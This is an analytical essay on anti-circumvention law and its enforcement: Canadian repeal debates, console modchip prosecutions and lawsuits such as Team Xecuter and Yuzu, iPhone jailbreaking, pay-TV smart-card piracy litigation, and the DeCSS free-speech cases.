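In November 2024 Canada's Parliament began to loosen the country's ban on circumvention. *An Act to amend the Copyright Act (diagnosis, maintenance and repair)* (2024) lets people circumvent technical measures only to diagnose, maintain or repair certain products. A companion act, Bill C-294, widened the exception for making products from different companies work together.

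The writer and technology activist Cory Doctorow wants Canada to go much further and repeal its anti-circumvention law. He told a conference in Montreal in October 2025 that countries adopted such laws under threat of American tariffs and now have tariffs anyway (Osman, 2025, *Trump's tariffs open the door to repealing anti-circumvention laws*). A threat of tariffs gives countries a reason to comply only if complying prevents the tariffs. He has since made his case to federal technology officials in a keynote speech, *Disenshittification Nation* (2026), presenting repeal as a way for Canada to make billions of dollars.

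*Digital elbows up* (2026) argues on economic grounds that manufacturers use locks to protect business models that have little to do with copying. For example, HP printers reject generic ink, and Apple takes up to 30% of what customers spend in iPhone apps. Without the ban, a Canadian company could offer its own app store and cheaper payments. The paper calls the 2024 interoperability act useless because manufacturers can add an access control.

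Doctorow overstates the Canadian law's reach when he writes that it has no exemptions for lawful purposes and criminalises anything a manufacturer dislikes. The law already had exceptions for purposes such as encryption research and security testing, its criminal penalties apply only to people who act knowingly and for commercial purposes, and the interoperability act permits some circumvention. But his complaint about locks on ink and apps is hard to dismiss, since legislators in Australia and judges in the United States have worried about the same thing.

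The IIPA (2026), a lobbying alliance of American copyright industries, has asked Canada to tighten its law again by repealing the repair act, which the alliance says "allows broad circumvention". Defenders of the ban can also point out that fully repealing it would breach Article 11 unless Canada left the WIPO treaty, and that Canada accepted anti-circumvention clauses in its trade agreements with the United States and the EU. Repeal would be an odd response to American tariffs because it would also break a promise to the EU while Canada is seeking closer ties with Europe. Geist (2026) warns in *Elbows Up With Europe Too* that those ties could also put pressure on Canadian digital policy.

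The United States also still has leverage beyond the tariffs it has already imposed. Doctorow recounts in *How Canada can help Americans and defeat America* (2026) that Canada cancelled its planned tax on large technology companies after the United States threatened further tariffs, and that the United States later imposed tariffs of 50% anyway. He takes this as proof that concessions don't work, but the cancellation also suggests that the Canadian government still feared something worse than the tariffs it already faced.

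By December 2026 no country appeared to have repealed its ban in response to the tariffs. Trade talks between Canada and the United States had collapsed, but the digital bills listed that October in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280* (Geist, 2026) concerned lawful access to data, social media, AI and privacy. In Britain, the parliamentary petition *Support UK innovation & reform copyright law to curb tech giants* (MacKeith) calls for reform of the 2003 rules, partly so that farmers can repair their own tractors. If even one country with capable programmers legalised the tool trade, other governments would have to block the downloads or pursue the users.

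## What happened to the people who sold console modchips and jailbreak tools?

Most of the sellers whom American courts could reach lost their businesses, and some owe sums they will probably never pay. Two alleged ringleaders in France and China stayed free, and customers soon found other modchip suppliers. Console makers have done more than courts to punish ordinary users, because they can cut off a modified console without suing.

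### Team Xecuter

Team Xecuter sold devices for playing copied games on consoles made by Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft. It boasted of having been in the business since 2002, according to *Digital Millennium Copyright Act & Wire Fraud* (2022), a case summary from the US government's intellectual property enforcement centre, the IPR Center. Its kit for the Nintendo Switch included a small tool that short-circuited the console to put it into recovery mode, which let the owner install the group's firmware, SX OS. Customers had to buy a licence to play pirated games on SX OS.

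The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group “Team Xecuter” in Custody* describes Team Xecuter as a group of more than a dozen people around the world. Developers looked for flaws in consoles, suppliers made the circumvention devices, and resellers sold them under a changing list of brand names. The IPR Center put the group's revenue at tens of millions of dollars. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted three men on 11 felony counts each, including wire fraud, money laundering, and trafficking in circumvention devices. Each man's fate depended largely on where he was living.

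Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic, ran websites that advertised console modchips and jailbreak tools. The Dominican authorities arrested him in September 2020 and deported him, so the United States did not have to extradite him. He pleaded guilty to two circumvention offences, conspiracy and trafficking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced*. Prosecutors wanted five years in prison, partly to deter others, while his lawyers asked for 19 months, TorrentFreak reported. Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced him to 40 months in February 2022.

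Lasnik was open about wanting to deter others. In a transcript quoted by Nintendo Life, he asked Nintendo's lawyer what else could convince people that there is "no glory in this hacking/piracy", and said that his role sometimes includes sending a message. He added that he would normally have imposed five years, and that Max Louarn, the alleged leader, might get "double-digit years" if he was ever sentenced. Bowser's lawyers had told him that their client had an untreated leg condition and had spent six months of the pandemic locked in a cell for at least 23 hours a day.

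Bowser also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution. A separate civil judgment in *Nintendo of America Inc v. Bowser* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, added $10 million. His lawyers said he had made about $320,000 in seven years, or roughly $3,800 a month. Bowser has put his pay at $1,000 a month or less, and Gizmodo gives his figure as a few hundred dollars. Even by his lawyers' figure, he owes about 45 times what he earned.

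In prison, Gary Bowser paid Nintendo $25 a month from a job that earned him a dollar an hour. He had paid $175 by his early release in 2023, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Switch hacker Gary Bowser released from jail*. At that rate, he would need about 48,000 years to clear his $14.5 million debt. Nintendo Life (2024) reported that under the agreement he pays 20–30% of whatever he has left after rent and other necessities. A debt of $1 million would therefore probably have cost him about as much in practice.

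Police in Tanzania arrested Louarn, a Frenchman, while he was on holiday there, also in September 2020. A court in Dar es Salaam found the arrest illegal, and he flew home by private plane on a roundabout route, according to Nintendo Wire's account of an interview he gave to the newspaper *Le Monde* in 2022. France does not extradite its own citizens, but Louarn has lost access to his foreign bank and cryptocurrency accounts and risks arrest whenever he travels. He denied any involvement with Team Xecuter and said that Bowser had pleaded guilty to things he hadn't done.

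If the 2020 charges are true, neither prison nor a lawsuit deterred him from returning to the business. In 1994 American agents lured him back to the United States with a false invitation to a birthday party, and he spent more than five years in prison over earlier piracy. Sony sued him in 2005, and he had to pay $5 million.

The third man, Yuanning Chen, lived in Shenzhen, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States. In January 2022, after several attempts to arrest and extradite Louarn and Chen, the IPR Center still called them "outstanding fugitives". The Justice Department confirmed the following month that it held neither man, and neither seems to have appeared in an American court since.

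Federal agents seized 11 of Team Xecuter's websites in November 2021, and the IPR Center says the investigation effectively shut down the leading producer of modchips. That is true of the brand, since SX OS stopped receiving updates, but Chinese manufacturers were already selling copies of the group's chips under the name HWFLY. In 2023 a hobbyist released Picofly, free firmware that turned a general-purpose circuit board costing a few dollars into a Switch modchip. The firmware may well count as a circumvention tool under section 1201, but the board almost certainly doesn't.

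### The case against Matthew Crippen

Prosecutors have had less success with people who modify consoles on a small scale. Matthew Crippen, a student in Anaheim, California, modified Xbox 360 consoles at home for a fee. In 2008 an investigator from the games industry's trade association paid him $60 to modify a console and secretly filmed him doing it. Crippen faced up to ten years in prison under section 1201's criminal provisions.

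Crippen's trial opened in Los Angeles in December 2010. Judge Philip Gutierrez ruled that the government had to prove Crippen knew he was breaking the law. The investigator then testified that Crippen had tested the console with a pirated game, which would have helped to prove this. But the investigator had never mentioned the game in his reports, and the prosecutors had not told the defence about it. They dropped the charges on the third day.

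The dismissal did not change the law, and people went on modifying Xboxes. The case also suggests how much work it would take to make punishment more likely for individuals. After more than a year of preparation, an undercover purchase and a federal trial, the government failed to convict even a man who had advertised online and let a stranger film him.

### Circumvention or ordinary infringement?

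Companies that sue sellers can often choose between two kinds of claim, with very different damages. Section 1201 caps statutory damages at $2,500 per device or act, but for wilful copyright infringement a court can award up to $150,000 per work. A shop that sells 300 modified consoles with the same ten pirated games on each could owe $750,000 for the consoles and $1.5 million for the games.

Nintendo's earlier lawsuits mostly concerned websites that distributed copied games. The law firm Dorsey's *Nintendo Commences Legal Battle Against Real World Bowser* (2021) noted that the civil case against Bowser differed because it rested mainly on circumvention. Such claims do not always produce large awards. In *Nintendo of America Inc v. Minh* (2021), a judge in the same Seattle court awarded Nintendo $2,500 by default against one seller.

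Nintendo's 2024 case against Tropic Haze, the developer of Yuzu, also rested mainly on circumvention, although Destructoid describes it as a copyright infringement case. Yuzu was an emulator, a program that let a PC run Switch games. The games are encrypted, and Yuzu decrypted them with keys that users had to supply. Tropic Haze settled for $2.4 million about a week after Nintendo sued, and stopped distributing the program. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether a program counts as a circumvention tool if it works only with keys supplied by users.

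The developer of a second emulator, Ryujinx, also stopped that year after Nintendo approached him. But both programs were open source, so anyone could copy and modify the code. Other developers soon released successors under new names, even though the code-hosting site GitHub removed more than 8,000 copies of Yuzu at Nintendo's request.

Ryan Daly ran a Michigan shop called Modded Hardware, which sold modified Switches and the MIG Switch, a cartridge that plays copied games on an unmodified console. When Nintendo threatened to sue in March 2024, he agreed to stop but carried on. Nintendo then sued him for both trafficking and copyright infringement, alleging that he usually installed pirated games on the consoles he sold, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wins $2 Million settlement against Switch modchip seller*. He listed 17 defences before accepting a $2 million judgment in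 September 2025.

TorrentFreak found no breakdown of the $2 million between the two kinds of claim. At the statutory maximums, it would cover 800 devices or about 13 games. Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo secures $2 million settlement against Switch modder* reports that Daly also had to hand over his web address and accepted a ban on reverse engineering Nintendo's systems. That ban goes further than section 1201, which permits some reverse engineering to make programs work together. Daly's shop is gone, but the makers of the MIG Switch are abroad, and in 2025 they released an update that made it work on Nintendo's Switch 2.

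The largest recent award was entirely for ordinary copyright infringement. Nintendo accused James Williams, an Arizona man known online as Archbox, of running "pirate shops" that gave away Switch games and of distributing circumvention software. Nintendo of America's *[Proposed] Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) listed violations of section 1201 but calculated the whole $4.5 million as $150,000 for each of 30 infringed games. Nintendo would have needed to prove at least 1,800 violations to get the same sum under section 1201. Williams never answered the lawsuit, and Judge Lauren King granted the request in full in September 2026, according to Gamereactor's *A Permanent Injunction Follows Nintendo's $4.5 Million Judgment* (2026). She also barred him from distributing circumvention software.

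| Case | Legal basis | Result | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crippen, 2010 | Circumvention | Prosecutors dropped the charges | Other people kept modifying Xboxes |
| Bowser, 2021–2022 | Circumvention | 40 months in prison and a $14.5 million debt | The brand vanished and Chinese copies replaced it |
| Yuzu, 2024 | Mainly circumvention | $2.4 million settlement | Other developers released successors |
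| Daly, 2025 | Circumvention and infringement | $2 million agreed judgment | His shop closed, but the devices stayed on sale elsewhere |
| Williams, 2026 | Both, with damages only for infringement | $4.5 million default judgment | The judge barred him from distributing games and tools |

None of these civil cases went to trial, because the defendants either settled or failed to appear. Nintendo won a default *Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2020) against the operators of eight websites that sold Switch-hacking devices after they failed to appear. Sony's lawsuit over the PlayStation 3's secret key also ended by agreement, in the *Final Judgment Upon Consent and Permanent Injunction* (2011). A small seller can rarely afford to test a defence against a company with Nintendo's resources, so these outcomes reflect who could pay for lawyers more than they reflect the limits of the law. Nintendo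 has also won abroad, most recently in the Netherlands, according to Nintendo Life's *Nintendo Wins Court Case Ruling The Sale Of Switch "Circumvention Devices" Unlawful* (2026).

### Phones and the jailbreaking exemption

Apple, by contrast, does not appear to have sued the makers of the popular iPhone jailbreaking tools, either before or after the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for jailbreaking in 2010, which Apple had opposed. Most of the makers gave their work away. The exemption did not cover them, but they kept publishing. Free tools had been available since 2007, so it is hard to credit the exemption with increasing the supply.

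Jailbreaking later declined for reasons that had little to do with courts. Apple fixed the flaws that the tools relied on, made its phones harder to break into and added features that people had once jailbroken their phones to get. In 2015 the exploit broker Zerodium announced a $1 million payment for a way to jailbreak an iPhone remotely, and Apple later began offering rewards of up to $1 million. Such sums gave people who found serious flaws a good reason to sell them quietly. That reduced the supply of free tools for ordinary owners, but it may have increased the supply of exploits to governments, which were among the brokers' customers.

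In 2019 Apple sued Corellium, a Florida company it had earlier tried to buy. Corellium sells virtual iPhones, which are software copies of the phone that researchers can inspect on a computer. Apple claimed that Corellium infringed the copyright in the iPhone's operating system and trafficked in tools for getting around its security. In December 2020 Judge Rodney Smith ruled that the copying was fair use, largely because it helped security research. He let the trafficking claim continue because the fair use ruling did not resolve it.

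The two companies settled the trafficking claim on confidential terms in 2021, days before trial. An appeals court largely upheld the fair use ruling in 2023. Corellium kept selling its product throughout, and in 2025 Cellebrite, which makes phone-searching equipment for police forces, agreed to buy the company. Unlike Daly, Corellium had paying corporate customers and could afford years of litigation. But the court never ruled on the trafficking claim, so a company that sells similar tools for testing chips could not rely on Corellium's fair use victory.

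### Punishment by the manufacturer

Console makers can also punish users directly. In November 2009 Microsoft cut off modified Xbox 360s from its online service, which then had about 20 million members. Press estimates of the number of consoles banned ran as high as one million, or about 5% of the membership, which is more cases than any prosecutor could bring. But the owners could still play offline, and some sold their consoles to buyers who didn't know about the ban.

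Since May 2025, Nintendo's American terms have allowed it to make a console permanently unusable if the owner bypasses its restrictions. So far it has mostly blocked consoles from its online services instead, including Switch 2s whose owners had used the MIG Switch. Nintendo mistakenly banned at least one owner who had bought second-hand cartridges and who then had to persuade it to lift the ban.

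In the earlier invented example, the modchip buyer gained $140. If a ban destroyed a console worth $450, the threat would deter that buyer once the chance of a ban exceeded about 31%. A manufacturer might well reach 31%, since it can check every console that connects, in any country, at almost no cost per console. It cannot check consoles that stay offline. A ban affects the seller only by making the product less attractive.

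Manufacturers can also fix the flaw that a jailbreak exploits. In October 2026 a hacker used AI to produce the first jailbreak of the Switch 2, as GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbroken for the first time thanks to AI* reported. It required a $25 program from Nintendo's online shop but no modchip. Nintendo withdrew the program from sale, and by November 10 an update had apparently fixed the flaw, according to Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*. This took less than three weeks, compared with about two years for Nintendo's lawsuit against Williams. Owners who had already bought the program could keep the jailbreak by refusing the update, though a console without current software generally can't go online or run the newest games.

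## What did pay-TV piracy laws achieve against sellers, viewers and rival firms?

Satellite broadcasters had to choose between suing pirates and updating their equipment long before console makers did. Anyone with a dish in a satellite's coverage area can receive its signal, so the broadcaster encrypts its programmes and gives each subscriber a smart card, whose chip supplies the receiver with decryption keys. In the 1990s pirates learned to reprogram these cards, and dealers began selling altered cards and the devices for altering them.

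Pay-TV broadcasters had laws written specially for them, some with far heavier penalties than section 1201. They used these laws against dealers, thousands of viewers and, in two cases, a rival firm. The laws shut down many dealers and frightened many viewers, but replacing the cards probably did more to end the piracy.

### What the statutes punish

The U.S. Code covers satellite signals in section 605 of its communications code, *Unauthorized publication or use of communications*, and cable in section 553, *Unauthorized reception of cable service*. Both sections punish unauthorised viewing and supplying equipment for it. The European Union's *Directive 98/84/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998) requires member states to ban only commercial dealing in "illicit devices", including installing and advertising them. It leaves private possession to national law. Canada's rules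 are in the *Radiocommunication Act* (1985).

| Law | Private viewer | Supplier of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| US section 605 (satellite) | Up to $2,000 and six months in prison; damages of $1,000 to $10,000 per violation | Up to $500,000 and five years per device; damages of $10,000 to $100,000 per device |
| US section 553 (cable) | Up to $1,000 and six months; damages of $250 to $10,000 for the whole case | Up to $50,000 and two years for a first offence; the court can add $50,000 to the damages |
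| EU directive | Left to member states | Member states choose penalties, which need not be criminal |
| Canada | Up to C$10,000 and six months; damages of no more than C$1,000 | Up to C$5,000 and one year, or C$25,000 for a company |

A seller of 1,000 devices would owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million under section 1201. Under section 605, the same seller would owe between $10 million and $100 million, unless they had no reason to know the sales were illegal. Few dealers could pay even the minimum, so the higher damages probably deterred them less than the figures suggest.

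Prosecutors were unlikely to charge viewers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1066* advises prosecutors to reserve section 605 for repeated and flagrant violations that continue despite milder measures. Any action against people watching at home was therefore up to the broadcasters.

### Canada's grey market

For years Canadians did not know whether their law covered one of the most popular kinds of unauthorised viewing, which was subscribing to American satellite television under a false American postal address. Signals from the American companies DirecTV and EchoStar reached much of Canada, but neither company had a licence to serve Canadians. Some viewers used pirated cards, which was plainly illegal. Others paid the full subscription price and used an address supplied by their dealer. The House of Commons of Canada's *The Black and Grey Satellite Market* calls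 this second group the grey market.

Canada's Radiocommunication Act forbids decoding an encrypted signal without permission from its lawful distributor. A majority of British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled that this did not apply to American signals, which Canada did not regulate. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that ruling in *Bell ExpressVu v. Rex* in April 2002. It held that decoding a signal without permission was illegal even if nobody in Canada could lawfully give that permission.

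By then, according to an industry survey, 520,000 to 700,000 Canadian households were receiving unauthorised American services. The estimate was rough because researchers counted satellite owners in southwestern Ontario who could not or would not name their provider, then scaled that up to the whole country. Even so, it suggests that the illegal market was about as large as the smaller of Canada's two licensed satellite companies.

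The police and the broadcasters said they would pursue dealers and leave viewers alone, but the Act's penalties for dealers were weak. The maximum fine for an individual dealer is half that for a viewer, although the dealer faces a longer prison term and each day counts as a separate offence. Even the lawyer who had just won the Supreme Court case complained that punishment was cumbersome to apply, according to The Wire Report's *Radiocommunication Act lacks “teeth”, needs changes, says ExpressVu lawyer* (2002). A later bill would have raised the maximum fine for an individual dealer to C$25,000, but the Government of Canada's current text of the Act still has the old figure.

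The parliamentary committee that reported on the grey market also considered why people wanted American dishes. Many were looking for channels in Spanish, Arabic, Greek or Russian that licensed companies did not carry. The committee recommended letting Canadian companies offer more foreign channels, and expected most of these viewers to come back.

The grey market is the pay-TV case that most resembles a restriction on where an AI chip may operate. The supplier had been paid and the equipment worked as designed, but the customer was in the wrong country. A false address was enough to get around the restriction, so nobody had to break any encryption.

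### DirecTV pursues the buyers

DirecTV first tried a technical remedy called an electronic countermeasure. In January 2001 it sent a signal that disabled many pirated cards at once. Dealers responded with devices that made the disabled cards work again. Techdirt's *Suit Accuses DirecTV Of Bombarding Users With Piracy Threats* (2002) reported that getting around the security became even easier in some ways.

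DirecTV also sued businesses that sold smart-card programmers and obtained their customer lists. It could not detect by satellite who was watching, but the lists gave the name and address of everyone who had bought a device from those sellers.

DirecTV then wrote to more than 100,000 buyers, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Sosa v. DIRECTV, Inc* (2006). It accused each recipient of stealing its signal and claimed that company records proved it, but it had no information about how anyone had used the equipment. DirecTV threatened to sue recipients unless they surrendered the equipment and paid a settlement, and it repeated its threats when some of them telephoned to say they were innocent. The digital rights group EFF later put the totals at over 170,000 letters and more than 24,000 lawsuits in *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession*.

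The usual settlement was $3,500, according to East Bay Express' *There's No Such Thing as Free HBO*. That would have paid for more than three years of DirecTV's premium service, but EFF lawyer Jason Schultz pointed out it was less than the cost of hiring a lawyer. Even an innocent person therefore had a good reason to pay. Unlike public prosecutors, who have to spend money to catch more offenders, DirecTV could make money by accusing more people, so it had little incentive to weed out the innocent.

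Buyers with lawful uses soon complained. One was an electrical engineer who had designed smart cards for medical and security systems and had bought card-programming devices for working at home. Schultz said DirecTV had even sued people who did not own satellite dishes. The company's spokesman, Robert Mercer, replied that false accusations were very rare and that every device DirecTV had seized or seen on sale contained code for stealing its programmes. Schultz accepted that most of the people sued had probably pirated the signal at some point. But if even 5% of the 170,000 letters went to innocent people, that would be 8,500.

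Courts gradually limited what DirecTV could do with a customer list. In *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Treworgy* (2004), DirecTV had shipping records showing that Mike Treworgy had bought two devices. Possessing such a device can be a crime under the federal Wiretap Act, and DirecTV argued that it could therefore sue him for possession. Trial courts had split almost evenly on this question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Rights of Action and the Wiretap Act*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that DirecTV could sue only people who had intercepted, disclosed or used its signal, because possession alone did the company no more than hypothetical harm. DirecTV had about 1,800 complaints pending in Florida alleging violations of the same device ban.

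DirecTV could still sue for actual interception, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit confirmed in *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Bennett* (2006), but a sales record did not prove that anyone had watched anything. In *DIRECTV Inc. v. Robson*, heard by the same court, DirecTV lost its interception claims, but the judges revived its claims that the defendant had modified and assembled pirate devices.

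Those device claims were valuable because the minimum damages under section 605 were $10,000, ten times the minimum for viewing. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the device ban covers people who help others intercept signals, not those who only use or tinker with the equipment, according to EFF's *Court Blocks DirecTV's Heavy-Handed Legal Tactics*. After the ruling, DirecTV could no longer use the device ban to sue ordinary viewers in the western states.

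In 2004, DirecTV agreed to stop suing people merely for owning general-purpose smart-card equipment, and to investigate claims of innocence. It kept pursuing buyers of "unloopers" and "bootloaders", which revived disabled cards and had few other uses. People who had already paid in response to DirecTV's letters could not recover their money under racketeering law, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Sosa* that the constitutional right to petition the courts protected the letters.

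### The rival accused of sponsoring pirates

Two broadcasters accused a competitor, NDS, of helping pirates break their smart cards. NDS was a subsidiary of Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation and supplied smart-card technology to DirecTV and others. One of the broadcasters, the French company Canal+, sued NDS in California in 2002 for more than $1 billion. It alleged that NDS had extracted the secret code from Canal+'s cards at a laboratory in Israel and then arranged for a pirate website to publish it. NDS denied this. No court ruled on the allegation, because Canal+'s parent company dropped the case after agreeing to sell its Italian pay-TV business to News Corporation.

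EchoStar made similar allegations in 2003. It said that NDS had reverse-engineered EchoStar's cards and leaked the results online to discredit NagraStar, the rival security firm that EchoStar half owned, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Battle, Loses War In News Corp. Unit Piracy Case*. Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008) reported that EchoStar had to replace more than 9 million cards.

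At the 2008 trial, EchoStar had to show that NDS had taken its cards apart, that NDS's laboratory was connected to anonymous messages on the internet, and that those messages were connected to EchoStar's losses. EchoStar said that the person posting as "Nipper" was Christopher Tarnovsky, a known pirate who also worked for NDS. His pay came through HarperCollins, a publisher that News Corporation also owned. This looked suspicious, but it did not establish who had written the messages or on whose orders. That was harder to prove because security firms hired hackers to study piracy, and one firm's pirate could be another's "consultant", as Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty* put it. NDS's lawyer argued that EchoStar simply wanted somebody else to pay for its new cards.

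The jury found that NDS had violated federal communications law and California's penal code, ABC News reported. But it let EchoStar choose between $45.69 in actual damages, the price of one smart card, and $1,500 in statutory damages, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*. NDS said the award concerned a single incident with a test card, according to Advanced Television's *NDS v Nagrastar, nominal damages* (2008). The judge later rejected EchoStar's request for $94.6 million, Courthouse News reported.

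EchoStar then lost the dispute over legal fees. An appeals court treated NDS as the overall winner because it had defeated the claims that EchoStar valued in the billions, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Special Fee-Shifting Statutes*. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Final Judgment* awarded NDS $17.9 million in fees, about 12,000 times the statutory damages. The Supreme Court declined to hear EchoStar's challenge, Advanced Television reported in *Supreme Court win for NDS* (2012).

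The verdict is consistent with NDS having leaked nothing, but it is also what we would expect if a careful sponsor had used people nobody could firmly tie to it. EchoStar had plenty of money, five years to prepare and a court that could order NDS to hand over documents. Someone accusing a foreign intelligence agency usually has no court that can order the agency to do the same.

### Lawsuits or new cards?

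No study appears to have separated the effect of the lawsuits from that of the new cards, but the timing suggests that the cards did more to reduce piracy. Congress set section 605's heavy device penalties in 1988, yet satellite piracy flourished throughout the following decade. Mercer himself said of the dealers, "we shut them down, and another one pops up". DirecTV switched off its last widely pirated generation of cards in 2004, and pirates never publicly broke the replacement to a comparable extent.

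EchoStar, which was covered by the same statute, is a rough comparison for DirecTV. It also replaced its cards in the mid-2000s, but pirates broke the new ones and it had to replace them again by 2009. The quality of the cards probably explains most of the difference between the two companies. But DirecTV had also sued far more viewers, and fear of a $3,500 demand may well have kept some viewers from looking for another source of free television.

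Countermeasures sent by satellite were cheap and reached every connected card, including those in Canada, but dealers could often undo them within weeks. New cards resisted piracy for longer but cost much more. At an assumed $10 each, replacing 9 million cards would cost $90 million before postage. The law probably helped most by slowing the piracy trade between replacements.

Broadcasters could replace their card security because the card was a cheap, removable part and the receiver was useless without a continuing signal. An AI chip can keep working without its maker's involvement unless its designers prevent this, and a hostile owner won't send it back for an upgrade.

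### Streaming boxes

Newer pirates often need only one working subscription, because they can decrypt a channel once and send it over the internet to customers with a cheap box or an app. Dish Network, as EchoStar's television business is now called, has used section 605 against such services. In 2018 a Florida court ordered the operators of SET TV to pay Dish $90.2 million, or $500 for each of 180,398 subscribers. But some American judges have held that sections 605 and 553 do not cover programmes that a customer receives purely over the internet, so companies often rely on copyright law instead. In 2020 Congress made it a felony to run a commercial pirate streaming service, but the law again did not target viewers.

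Canadian broadcasters used both kinds of law in 2016, when they won a temporary order against dealers selling boxes loaded with pirate streaming apps. The dealers said the boxes were ordinary hardware with lawful uses. The Federal Court paid more attention to their advertising, which promoted the boxes as a way to stop paying for cable.

The EU's 1998 directive covers software and paid online services, so it could plausibly apply to an app that unlocks a subscription channel. It fits less well when a box only plays a copy that someone else has already decrypted. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice applied copyright law to such a box, on which a Dutch seller had installed links to pirate sites. The court held that selling the box was itself a communication of the films to the public, which required the copyright owners' permission.

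## Can a court suppress a key or program once it is published?

A court can order a particular person to take down a decryption key or program, but it can seldom take the information out of circulation. Modchips and pirate smart cards have to be manufactured for each new customer, so closing a factory reduces the supply. By contrast, anyone who has a key or program can copy it for free and pass it on.

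An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, also binds few people. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that a court cannot enjoin the world at large. In American federal courts, an injunction covers the defendants, their employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It does not cover a stranger who copies the same key independently. Section 1201 still applies to the stranger, but the plaintiff has to bring another lawsuit to enforce it.

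People who publish code in the United States can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Sellers of hardware rarely can.

### Why courts can restrict code even though it is speech

The legal argument starts from the premise that code can express ideas. Two professors argued this in challenges to export controls on encryption software, as Judge Krause recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). In *Bernstein* (1999), the Ninth Circuit found that cryptographers used source code, the human-readable form of a program, to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened. In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held more broadly that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

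But code also makes machines do things. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS in November 1999 with an article about it. Judge Kaplan ordered him to remove the program and to stop knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a programmer could learn something from reading DeCSS. It also pointed out that a cook has to understand a recipe and follow it, while someone who understands none of DeCSS can run it with a click.

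The level of protection then depends on the law's purpose. If a law restricts speech because of its message, the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means, and few laws meet that test. If the law has another purpose and restricts speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

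The Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny because section 1201 restricted DeCSS for what it made a computer do, regardless of what it might teach a reader. The judges compared this to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them. They upheld the order because Corley had suggested no way of sharing the ideas in DeCSS without giving the whole world a working program. Congress could have punished only the people who used DeCSS illegally, but intermediate scrutiny does not require Congress to choose the least restrictive law.

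Links raised a harder question, because website owners might stop linking to anything they had not checked. Kaplan therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for the link knew the program was on the other site, knew that offering the program was unlawful, and kept the link in order to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the linking ban without deciding whether the Constitution requires such a strict test.

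### Objections to the argument

Corley's lawyers said that code was no different from a blueprint, since DeCSS does nothing until somebody chooses to run it. Kaplan conceded that "function" was a proxy for the harm that users might do. He still thought the harm close enough to count, partly because he predicted that people were bound to use the program, and partly because every recipient could pass on perfect copies.

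The comparison with skeleton keys is also weaker than it looks, because nobody can remove the ideas from source code and leave a working program. A key will still open the door after a locksmith files off its slogan. David Touretzky, a computer scientist who testified for Corley, collected versions of the DVD-decryption method, including a description in plain English, and a programmer wrote it as a poem. A court that bans the program but permits the description has to draw a line somewhere between them.

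Corley could also point out that hundreds of other websites had posted DeCSS. Kaplan replied that excusing him for that reason would reward people for spreading a tool quickly. That is a good reason to hold Corley responsible, but it doesn't show that the injunction protected any films.

Finally, he objected that the ban prevented fair use, such as a student copying a clip for a documentary. The Second Circuit answered that fair use does not guarantee the most convenient method of copying, and that the student could film the screen with a camcorder.

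### The trade-secret route

In California, the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the encryption on DVDs, sued Andrew Bunner and many others who had posted DeCSS, arguing instead that the program contained its trade secrets. Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It can apply to someone who publishes the information knowing, or having reason to know, that another person obtained it improperly.

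A trial judge ordered the defendants to take DeCSS down in January 2000, but an appeals court reversed the order on free-speech grounds. The California Supreme Court ruled in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) that the First Amendment permits such an order if the plaintiff is likely to win its trade-secret claim. According to Stanford CIS (2003), the court called its decision "quite limited" and sent the case back for a fresh review of the facts. Justice Moreno, in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n, Inc. v. Bunner* (2003), read the ruling as holding only that the First Amendment does not bar all such injunctions, and agreed that appeals courts must review them independently instead of deferring to the trial judge.

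The association dropped the case in January 2004, and the following month the appeals court again rejected the injunction because there was too little evidence that the information had still been secret when the judge issued it. Publication can destroy a trade secret, so a company relying on trade-secret law has to reach a judge before the secret spreads, which on the internet may mean within hours. Section 1201, by contrast, still protects a lock after its keys are public, as the 321 Studios case showed.

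### Later rulings

In 2016 Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and the inventor Andrew Huang challenged section 1201 itself. Green wanted to study security flaws and publish a book about circumventing access controls. Huang wanted to sell a device that would save and edit video streams by defeating HDCP, which encrypts the connection between a video player and a television.

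By the time the courts considered their individual claims, Green had obtained an exemption for his research, and judges thought his book was not a circumvention tool. Huang lost in 2022 because his device would have exposed almost all streamed video to copying. The two then dropped those claims and argued that section 1201 was invalid for everyone. EFF (2023), which represented them, said the law burdened a vast amount of protected speech and was rarely used for its supposed purpose.

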